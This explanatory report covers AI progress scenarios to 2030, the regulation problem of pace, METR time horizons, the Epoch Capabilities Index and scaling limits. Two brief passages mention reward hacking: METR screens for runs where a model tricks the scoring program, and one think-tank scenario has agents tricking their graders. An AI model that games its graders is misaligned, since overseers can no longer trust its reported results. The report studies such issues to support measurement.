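# Plateau or disruptive progress in AI: how assumptions about the pace of change shape regulation and investment

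## What plateau and disruptive progress mean, and why every rule assumes one or the other

Plateau and disruptive progress are two expectations about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will improve. In a plateau, the best systems gain little new capability for years, although people may keep finding uses for existing systems. Under disruptive progress, AI improves so fast that rules and institutions built for today's systems stop working within a few years. Lawmakers, regulators and investors assume one or the other whenever they set a date, a definition or a budget, usually without saying which.

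"Near-disruptive" has no standard definition. Here it means progress just short of disruptive, where existing rules keep working only because somebody substantially rewrites them every year or two. Both definitions depend on how well an institution can keep up with the technology, so the same year of progress can be disruptive for a treaty but only a nuisance for an agency that can update its guidance in a month.

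Acceleration is a separate idea. It means that the rate of progress rises, so each equal step, such as a doubling, takes less time than the one before. Progress can disrupt without accelerating. If a capability doubles every year, its pace is constant, but it is 32 times as large after five years.

### How developers build and test a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. Developers train it instead of programming it rule by rule. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* that it consists of parameters, which are numbers that encode what the model has learned. Their working paper comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word across a vast body of text, and the developer keeps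 adjusting the parameters to improve the predictions. Since about 2024, developers have put much more effort into a further stage, reinforcement learning for reasoning. They give the model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and code, and reward the step-by-step working that reaches the right answer.

Training and running a model both take computing power, or compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and for frontier models it has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. More compute when running a model lets it work on a problem for longer before answering. Performance has improved so regularly with more parameters, data and compute that researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to the relationship. These laws describe past data, and theory partly explains them but does not guarantee that the next tenfold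 increase will bring anything useful.

Capability means what a system can do under test, usually on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule and often a human score for comparison. The people behind that human score vary between benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it comes from online crowd workers, while on MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects, it represents the 95th percentile of people sitting the relevant exams. Designers also choose tasks to challenge the systems of their day. BIG-Bench Hard consists of tasks that language models were failing when it was compiled, and within a few years models had reached the top of the scale.

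### Capability, use and effect

The question "How fast is AI moving?" combines three separate questions: how fast capability grows, how fast use spreads through firms, public services and daily life (which economists call diffusion), and how much harm or benefit follows.

People who argue about whether AI has "plateaued" are often answering different questions. Capability, adoption and effects can change at different rates. Capability may stop improving while offices spend a decade learning to use existing systems, or it may improve faster than organisations adopt it. Effects need not be proportional to the number of users either, since one criminal can do great damage with a system that finds flaws in software. A rule about dangerous capabilities therefore depends mostly on how capability changes, and a retraining scheme for office workers depends mostly on adoption and effects.

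### What governments think 2030 could look like

Hobbs and colleagues sort the possibilities for 2030 into four classes, defined by capability.

- **Progress stalls.** The best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They quickly do a range of tasks that take a person hours, but they still invent facts, lose the thread of long jobs and need detailed prompting and review. Existing methods have hit a ceiling and no new invention has lifted it, or investment has dried up. Use goes on spreading. The historical parallel is the passenger aircraft, which got rapidly faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.
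- **Progress slows.** Systems handle well-defined computer tasks that take a person hours or days, and their factual answers are usually reliable. People still set the tasks and review important decisions. The systems remain weak at learning new skills once in use. Antibiotics followed this pattern: a rush of discoveries from the 1940s to the 1960s, then fewer as the easy finds ran out.
- **Progress continues.** The years 2025 to 2030 bring as much change as 2020 to 2025. Systems complete many professional jobs that take a person about a month, provided the work is wholly digital, and they choose their own route within limits that people set. The parallel is Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power roughly every two years for five decades.
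- **Progress accelerates.** Systems match or surpass people on most or all cognitive abilities, keep learning on the job, and pursue broad goals that they can revise as circumstances change. Robots do complex work in many industries, though they mostly still lag behind people. Larger training runs, new methods and AI's own contribution to AI research combine to bring this about. DNA sequencing is the precedent, with costs that fell at an increasing rate between 2000 and 2020.

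The classes describe the path progress takes as well as where it ends up. For example, progress could be fast until 2027 and then stop. Hobbs and colleagues don't assign probabilities to these possibilities. The experts they consulted expected AI in 2030 to fall within the two middle classes, but with low confidence, and all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

The British scenarios are newer and cover more than capability. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026 by the UK Government Office for Science, has three capability trajectories. In the first, progress has slowed by 2030 and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In the second, progress has continued and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In the third, progress has taken off and AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks. The office describes five scenarios within these trajectories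 and scores each from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, four of which appear below. A high security score means that systems behave as intended and misuse stays limited.

| Scenario | Progress by 2030 | Capability | Adoption | Labour displacement | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | slowed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Open Frontier | slowed | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | continued | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
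| Transformation Economy | continued | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Take-Off | taken off | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Scenarios with the same level of AI capability can have different outcomes. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have equally capable AI, but in Open Frontier, models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with proprietary ones, so firms and attackers both adopt them cheaply. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also share a capability score. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment holds steady. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Even with a perfect forecast of capability, an employment ministry would not know which of these two outcomes to prepare for.

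The British exercise doesn't estimate likelihoods either. Its lowest capability score, 1, still means systems substantially better than those of 2026, so a department that tests a policy against all five scenarios has not tested it against a plateau. The OECD's lowest class is dated, because its evidence stops in October 2025. It estimated that a stalled AI could complete software tasks in 2030 that take a human about four hours. By February 2026, according to the Government Office for Science, the evaluation group METR had already measured AI completing 12-hour tasks with a success rate of around 50%. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than Hobbs and colleagues described.

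*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios arranged by speed of progress and by how few actors control development. In its Plateau scenario, good training data run out, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades their work, and investors lose patience. In one ending, AI shares crash, but coding assistants and research tools each keep tens of millions of users. In the other, a surprise breakthrough leads to a wave of automated hacking, so this ending is poor evidence that a plateau is dangerous in itself.

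The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* concludes more broadly from the same scenarios that wide use of existing systems is enough to rule out business as usual. This is plausible, but it is a claim about diffusion and gives no reason to expect capability to grow.

### Why a rule-maker cannot stay neutral

Without probabilities to go on, drafters still can't write a rule that takes no view on pace. A rule specifies a kind of system, attaches a duty to it and sets a date for review, and each of those choices suits some speeds of change better than others. A drafter who ignores pace in effect assumes that things will stay roughly as they are. Andrew Askland observed in his introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011) that regulations often address a "snapshot" of a technology that is already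 changing.

In one of the book's examples, from outside computing, the US Congress tied the requirements for meeting its ozone standard to the standard as it then stood and made no allowance for a change. Yet the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. Anyone who had thought about the updates would have seen that the requirements would stop making sense after one.

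Even declining to make a rule rests on an assumption about pace, because waiting assumes that there will be time to act later. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that if AI follows the path of electricity and computing, institutions will adapt, slowly but well enough. If it breaks with that path, familiar laws and tools may quickly become obsolete. Makrehchi would plan for both and watch for signs of which is happening, such as whether labour markets, schools and law absorb the changes within years or break down within months. Everyday uses would be subject to audits and liability, and extreme ones to a stricter regime. This is sensible, but somebody must still assume one pace or the other when deciding which uses are extreme and how soon the stricter regime has to be ready.

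When Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the government's scenarios for its own planning, it openly assumed high AI capability and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. There is a case for this choice, but it means the department cannot use the exercise to test its plans against a slowdown.

Two older ideas explain why guessing wrong has serious consequences. The first is the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. To avoid a technology's harms, people must foresee them while they can still change the technology. Collingridge argued in *The social control of technology* (1980) that this is rarely possible. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time the need is apparent,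 the technology is so embedded in economic and social life that changing it is expensive and slow. He advised people to stop trying to forecast better and to prefer decisions they can reverse or correct.

Fast progress presumably makes the dilemma worse, because by the time regulators understand a system, its successor may be replacing it. On a plateau, what they learn about this year's systems stays true.

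The historical record is the best argument against taking Collingridge too literally. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson reviewed some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found the tension real but far from disabling. Parson notes that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new kind of engine, for example, may produce exhaust that is already well understood. Countries also managed to clean up cars after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Even civilian nuclear power, Collingridge's prime example, has done far less harm than people feared in the 1970s.

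However, Parson counts catching up late as success only where the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. Parson lists diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities among the hardest cases to manage, and general-purpose AI fits that description much better than the car does.

The second idea is the pacing problem, the claim that law moves more slowly than technology. Marchant and colleagues devoted a book to it. Gary Marchant's chapter argued that the gap was widening because computing power and DNA sequencing were improving exponentially, while legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower than they were decades earlier. This leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others without any rules.

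Historians and sociologists of technology object to the picture of a race. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* points out that most specialists think societies shape their technologies, whereas public figures talk about AI as an outside force to which everyone must adapt. If the specialists are right, a government can also close the gap by influencing how fast the technology develops. The point is fair for whole societies, but it is less help to a medical regulator who has no say over chip supply or research budgets and has to plan around the pace of AI.

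Suppose a law requires this regulator to test the leading diagnostic AI systems every three years and publish the results, so that hospitals know what they are buying. On a plateau, this is a good rule because the tests cost little and the results stay accurate until the next round. Now suppose four new generations of systems arrive in 31 months, the first after twelve months, the next after another nine, then six, then four. The second round of tests is still five months away, so hospitals are choosing among systems that the regulator has never tested, even though it has met every deadline.

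## How the pace of progress is measured and projected

A regulator assessing whether a three-year testing cycle will keep up with AI needs some measure of pace, such as a benchmark score. No single benchmark can show a plateau in capability, however, because its scores stop at 100%. Hobbs and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 99.6% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students, against 42% for the older GPT-4o. Later models can gain at most 0.4 percentage points, so a chart of this score will be nearly flat from 2025 onwards, whether models have stopped improving at mathematics or have gone far beyond the exam.

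Test scores also miss progress at the bottom of the scale, since a model can get steadily closer to solving hard problems while still scoring zero on them. Switching to a harder test leaves room for improvement at the top, but it interrupts the record of progress because 40% on the new test can't be compared with 95% on the old one. Switching tests doesn't help with forecasting either. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that nobody can predict how the AIs of 2035 will score on tests hard enough to challenge them, because nobody has written those tests.

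Researchers get around this by placing tasks of very different difficulty on one scale with no upper limit. Much of the argument about pace relies on two such scales. METR's time horizon is measured in human working time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, has no natural unit but draws on more tests.

### The time horizon, step by step

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI succeeds at 50% of the time. METR starts with a suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded.

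METR then pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and times them. They generally get the same instructions as the AI. Usually about four people try each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 29% of the tasks as having no valid timing. For these, METR uses an expert's estimate.

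Next, the AI attempts every task about six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR then fits a curve for each model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, in minutes, and p is the model's chance of completing it. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. These log odds fall by β each time the task length doubles, and α sets their overall level. When p is 50%, the log odds are zero, so log₂(t) equals α/β and the time horizon is 2 to the power α/β, in minutes.

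METR originally put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 137 minutes and its 80% horizon at 26 minutes. These two points determine the curve, with α at about 4.1 and β at about 0.58. The curve gives GPT-5 an 86% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Extending it to 99% reliability gives a task of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. Still, a hospital or an air-traffic authority would care more about the high-reliability end of the curve than about the 50% point.

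The horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish several times faster than a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns against equating an eight-hour horizon with a day of ordinary work. The timed professionals start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, and an experienced employee who knows it would be quicker. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

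### How fast the horizon doubles

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and calculates the doubling time. In January 2026 it expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, switched to different testing software and remeasured 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares the results, and the last column of the table below shows the new doubling times as yearly growth.

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Yearly growth, new suite |
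|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record, from 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The whole-record figure on the new suite still uses the old estimates for pre-2023 models, which METR did not retest. The rows differ because growth was faster in the later years, so a forecaster has to decide how much of the past to count. Over four years, the horizon grows about 175-fold with a doubling time of 196 days and about 2,300-fold with one of 131 days.

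The columns disagree mostly because METR changed the tasks. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. METR thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and so show a slightly different trend. The 131-day figure has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days.

Outside analysts have mostly found the growth rate more robust than the individual time horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 131 days per doubling, an error of that size shifts the date at which models reach a given level by about five months, which is tolerable for most planning. ErnestScribbler could not rule out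 that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the growth rate.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI directly from the results and compared that with how long the task takes a person. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but some of its speed since 2023 may come from the tasks rather than the models, because models crossed that easier range between GPT-4, at under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60.

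### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from the record of who got what right. The basic formula is:

probability of success = σ(a(θ − b))

- θ (theta) is the model's ability, a single number for each model.
- b is the difficulty of the item, on the same scale as θ.
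- a is the item's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates models just below its difficulty from models just above.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number x into a probability between 0 and 1.

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If its ability is two units higher, its chance is 88% when the discrimination, a, is 1 and 98% when a is 2. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this formula for an index of mathematics questions that it scaled to match the ECI. The ECI itself uses whole benchmarks instead of individual questions. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce the known scores, and models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place all the benchmarks on one scale.

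A hypothetical example shows how this solves the problem of the 100% ceiling. Three models, each three units higher in ability than the last, take an easy test and a hard one, both with a discrimination of 1.

| Model | Ability (θ) | Easy test (b = 0) | Hard test (b = 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 1% |
| B | 3 | 95% | 18% |
| C | 6 | 99.8% | 82% |

Someone who looked only at the easy test would conclude that progress nearly stopped after model B, while someone who looked only at the hard test would think it had just started to accelerate. Fitting both tests together shows two equal steps of progress.

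METR's curve uses the same formula but fixes each task's difficulty as the logarithm of the time it takes a human, so a model's ability is the logarithm of its time horizon. This gives the result a unit that is easy to understand, but METR can use only tasks for which it has a human time. Epoch can combine many more benchmarks, but its scale is arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150, so a gain of 20 points is as big as the gap between those two models and has little meaning beyond that.

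Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this problem affects every measure of AI progress. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but no scale of AI capability has equal units in this sense. Lewis argues that benchmarks can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, so they can't show whether progress is accelerating or levelling off. The objection also applies to the fitted scales, because their equal steps are equal changes in log odds, a unit statisticians chose for convenience that needn't match equal gains in usefulness or danger. However, the argument weakens a forecast that models will pass a particular test by 2028 much less than it weakens a claim about acceleration, because the forecast needs only a ranking and a trend.

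### Did progress speed up?

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested for acceleration on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, its mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each. The slowest was a single straight line, meaning constant progress. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, and for other models. A third was a line that could bend once, at any date. The other five curved upwards, and the steepest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

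A flexible curve can always be made to fit the past, so Epoch tested the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. It fitted each curve to results up to a cut-off date, predicted the following six months and recorded the error. Then it moved the cut-off forward by one result and repeated the process. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a company that releases models more often can appear to be progressing faster.

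Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and on these the pair of straight lines predicted best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on this setting in training. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could have gone unnoticed.

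This is good evidence that progress has been faster since 2024 than before, but much weaker evidence that it keeps getting faster. Two straight lines describe a pace that rose once and then held steady, and several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch declined to name a precise growth rate. None of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling, although the two with separate line segments could have shown a slowdown. More recent evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests a further rise, to roughly twice the earlier pace at that company.

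METR leaves out curves with a ceiling because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data change the estimated ceiling enormously. This reason is statistically sound, but it also means that smooth exponential growth so far is little evidence about whether a plateau is coming.

### Why mathematics and programming may be special

The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics. Developers have worked hard on both, and both suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress on tasks without checkable answers may not have sped up similarly.

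METR's comparison of other fields, which Hobbs and colleagues reproduce, gives some idea of the variation in 2025.

| Kind of task | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 741 | 2.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 119 | 2.9 |
| Software engineering | 137 | 7 |
| Autonomous driving | 93 | 20 |
| Computer use | 1.8 | 4 |
| Web navigation | 2.5 | 5 |
| Simulated robotics | 1.8 | 6 |

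The horizons differ by a factor of about 400. The doubling times vary less, and in the last three rows, where the horizons were very short, they were shorter than in software. Rapid growth therefore extended beyond code and mathematics, though driving is a clear exception and every field except software has less data behind it. The table does not cover choosing a research topic, negotiating a contract or judging the quality of an argument.

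### Four projections to 2030

Hobbs and colleagues used the software row to quantify the OECD's four scenarios. They started from GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025 and assumed that it doubles every seven months. Their table gives 137 minutes, but one sentence in the paper gives 217, probably a misreading of METR's "2 hours 17 minutes".

In the stall scenario, the horizon doubles once more and stops at 274 minutes, or 4.6 hours. Under steady growth, it doubles every seven months. In the slowdown, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, so the first four take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months. Under acceleration, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the first three take 7, 6.3 and 5.7 months. These rules give the following horizons, in hours.

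| Rule | February 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | about 4 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Slowdown | about 4 | 25 | 62 |
| Steady growth | about 4 | 66 | 710 |
| Acceleration | about 4 | 180 | about 250,000 |

The last figure arises because the accelerating rule makes each doubling 10% shorter than the one before. The sum of the doubling times, 7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + …, never exceeds 70, so infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months. The twentieth doubling takes less than a month, and the fiftieth about a day. The projected horizon becomes infinite around June 2031, long after the formula has stopped being realistic. Hobbs and colleagues end all their projections at a time horizon of one month, because they think the measure stops being a useful indicator beyond that. They also call the 10% "relatively arbitrary". They would expect the accelerated scenario in 2027 if each doubling were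 30% shorter than the last, and in 2034 if it were 3% shorter.

The OECD counts a month as 43,830 minutes, which includes every hour of the day and night for about 30 days. METR measures human times in working hours, and that many hours would be about four months of full-time work. A month of full-time work is about 173 hours. With steady growth, AI would reach tasks of that length in spring 2029, more than a year before the OECD's date.

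The first real test of the four rules came early, in February 2026, when METR measured a horizon of roughly 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That was three times what any of the rules projects for that month. Even the accelerating rule doesn't reach 12 hours until late 2026.

Some of that gap comes from the change of tasks. On the January suite, GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes, and steady growth from there gives about 6.5 hours by February. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), which just includes 6.5. This one measurement therefore can't prove that the OECD's steady growth was too slow. It is strong evidence against the stall, whose ceiling of 4.6 hours lies below the whole interval, although the change of tasks makes this comparison less certain too.

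### When models outgrow the test

That interval is wide because METR has too few hard tasks. To find where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes, and by early 2026 it was running out of the first kind. Of the 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably, according to Cotra, who works at METR. The fitted curve therefore depends on a handful of results and on guesses about how long the remaining hard tasks take people.

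Most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In March, Cotra called the task suite "nearly saturated", even though METR had enlarged it. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The time horizon has no maximum score, but the length of the longest tasks that someone has built and timed still sets a ceiling. If METR had kept the old suite, its chart could have shown a plateau from mid-2026 caused entirely by the test.

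Extending the test to longer tasks is slow and expensive, because METR times people doing them, and a two-week task takes each person two weeks. In January METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The times for the others are estimates, so the measurements that matter most for today's most capable models are the least grounded in actual human work.

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays METR's findings that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or about 40 hours, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The OECD's accelerating rule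 gives 11 hours for November 2026 and doesn't reach 40 until the second half of 2027. The tasks have changed again, so the exact gap means little, but nothing in these figures looks like a plateau in software.

Models did less well on open-ended tasks. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR now rates newer models "borderline above the bar" on test design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

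Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tried six models, including the two at the top of its ECI, on real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from the ECI with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, Naam calculates, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its own tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. METR has always expected horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude, so these ratios are less damaging than they look. Naam's evidence on growth is more important. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.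 If that continues, the chart exaggerates how fast horizons are growing in real work, as well as how long they are. But this is four months of data from one company, and it calls for the same caution as Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

More data on work that requires a lot of judgment will come slowly. Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for tasks that are hard to check. Forecasters can argue about whether the doubling time for software tasks is three months or seven, but nobody has a reliable doubling time to extrapolate for designing a good experiment or weighing a philosophical argument.

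## Why progress could level off: diminishing returns and limits on inputs

The time horizon measured by METR grew exponentially while developers were multiplying the compute, data and money used to build each new model. Progress could level off because those inputs stop growing, or because adding more of them stops helping. Diminishing returns are partly inherent in how language models learn.

### Why equal gains need multiplied inputs

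A language model's error falls smoothly as the model and its training data grow, but each further reduction costs more than the last. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and summarised the results in one formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better.
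- N is the number of parameters, and A/N^a is the error that comes from the model being too small.
- D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training run, and B/D^b is the error that comes from too little training text.
- E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It can't be zero, because most sentences could sensibly continue in several ways.

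The Chinchilla formula estimates a language model's prediction error as E + A/N^a + B/D^b, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text in tokens. E is fixed, so adding parameters and text shrinks only the two fractions. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula after finding errors in the original constants. They put E at 1.82, A at 482, a at 0.348, B at 2,085 and b at 0.366. Because the exponents a and b are so small, halving the first fraction takes about 7.3 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 6.7 times as much text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so halving both takes about 49 times the compute.

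The table below starts from Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their results, and halves the reducible error twice.

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^23 FLOP (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 510 billion | 9.3 trillion | 0.078 | 1.896 |
| 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP | 3.8 trillion | 62 trillion | 0.039 | 1.856 |

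The second 49-fold increase in compute yields half as much improvement as the first. It also brings the total to nearly three times the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI lists.

These diminishing returns don't amount to a plateau. If compute grows fivefold a year, it increases 49-fold about every two years and five months, and the reducible error halves each time. Small changes in loss can also accompany large changes in what a model can do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared smaller and larger models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training methods were the same. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the time horizon by roughly the same factor, over about four orders of magnitude. The trend flattened slightly at the highest compute levels, perhaps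 because the largest Llama models were trained on no more text than the small ones.

The formula is much less useful for estimating how close today's models are to the floor. The original fit put the floor, E, at 1.69. The corrected value is 0.12 higher, and that difference is equal to most of the reducible error that remained in Chinchilla. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the formula's predictions got worse the further it was extrapolated to larger training runs.

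### How fast the inputs are growing

Most of the newest figures below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which it updated in November. The power figures and the older chip figure come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Input | Latest yearly growth | Older figure |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training frontier language models | 5-fold since 2020 | over 4-fold since 2010 |
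| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold | |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold since 2024 | about 6-fold in 2023 |
| Computing power per dollar of AI chips | 1.49-fold since 2023 | about 1.3-fold |
| Power capacity of OpenAI's data centres | about 3-fold, 2023 to 2025 | |

The fivefold figure is a long-run trend, and Epoch has little data on the leading companies' training runs since early 2025. Most of the growth comes from spending, which increases 3.5 times each year, while chips improve by about half.

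If developers stop increasing their budgets, their compute grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper. A tenfold increase takes 1/log₁₀(g) years, where g is the yearly growth factor. At 4-fold growth, roughly OpenAI's pace in 2024 and 2025, that is 1.7 years. At the older hardware rate of 1.3-fold it is 8.8 years, and at the newer rate of 1.49-fold it is 5.8. At either hardware rate, a developer that had planned on three tenfold increases in five years would not complete one.

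Longer training runs are one source of growth in training compute, and that source is due to run out even if budgets keep rising. Runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, according to Epoch AI, but a run of more than about nine months makes little economic sense because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods. Developers will reach that limit around 2027, give or take two years. Without longer runs, 5-fold annual growth in compute would slow to about 3.6-fold unless developers add chips faster.

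### Do better methods depend on compute?

Algorithmic progress means better methods that let developers reach the same result with less compute. If compute grows 4-fold in a year and methods become 3 times as efficient, a developer's "effective compute", the product of the two, grows 12-fold.

Nobody has measured well how fast the compute needed for a given AI capability falls. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho guesses that it falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho's 2024 estimate, with colleagues, was 3-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of about 3- to 4-fold, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 60-fold.

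The 60-fold figure measures catching up, because it tracks the cheapest model to reach a given level of capability. A developer can often build such a model by training a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. This method matters a lot to anyone worried about how soon dangerous capabilities will become cheap, but it doesn't help the most advanced developer, who has no better model to copy.

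Some of the measured progress in algorithms may also come from growth in compute. Ho describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. At 10^15 FLOP the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same loss, and at 3 × 10^16 FLOP it needed 26 times less. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the advantage exceeds a factor of 20,000, though that is five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls methods scale-dependent when their advantage grows with compute in this way. If most algorithmic progress is of this kind, it will slow when growth in compute slows.

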